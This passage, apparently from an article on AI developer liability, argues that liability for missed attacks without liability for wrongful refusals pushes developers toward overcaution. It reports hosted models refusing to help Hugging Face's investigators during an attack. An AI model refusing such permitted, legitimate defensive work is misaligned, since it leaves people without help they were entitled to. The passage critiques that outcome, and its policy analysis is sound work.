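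Liability can also make developers too cautious. A developer that is liable for missed attacks, but not for refusing harmless requests, has a reason to refuse more. That would hurt people like Hugging Face's investigators, whom hosted models refused to help in the middle of an attack. Excusing developers who meet a fixed standard would ease that pressure, since blocking more than the standard requires would give them no further legal protection. They would also have little legal reason to stop attacks that the standard doesn't cover, so whoever writes it would have to keep it up to date. FAR.AI plans to revise its own standard as attacks and defences change.
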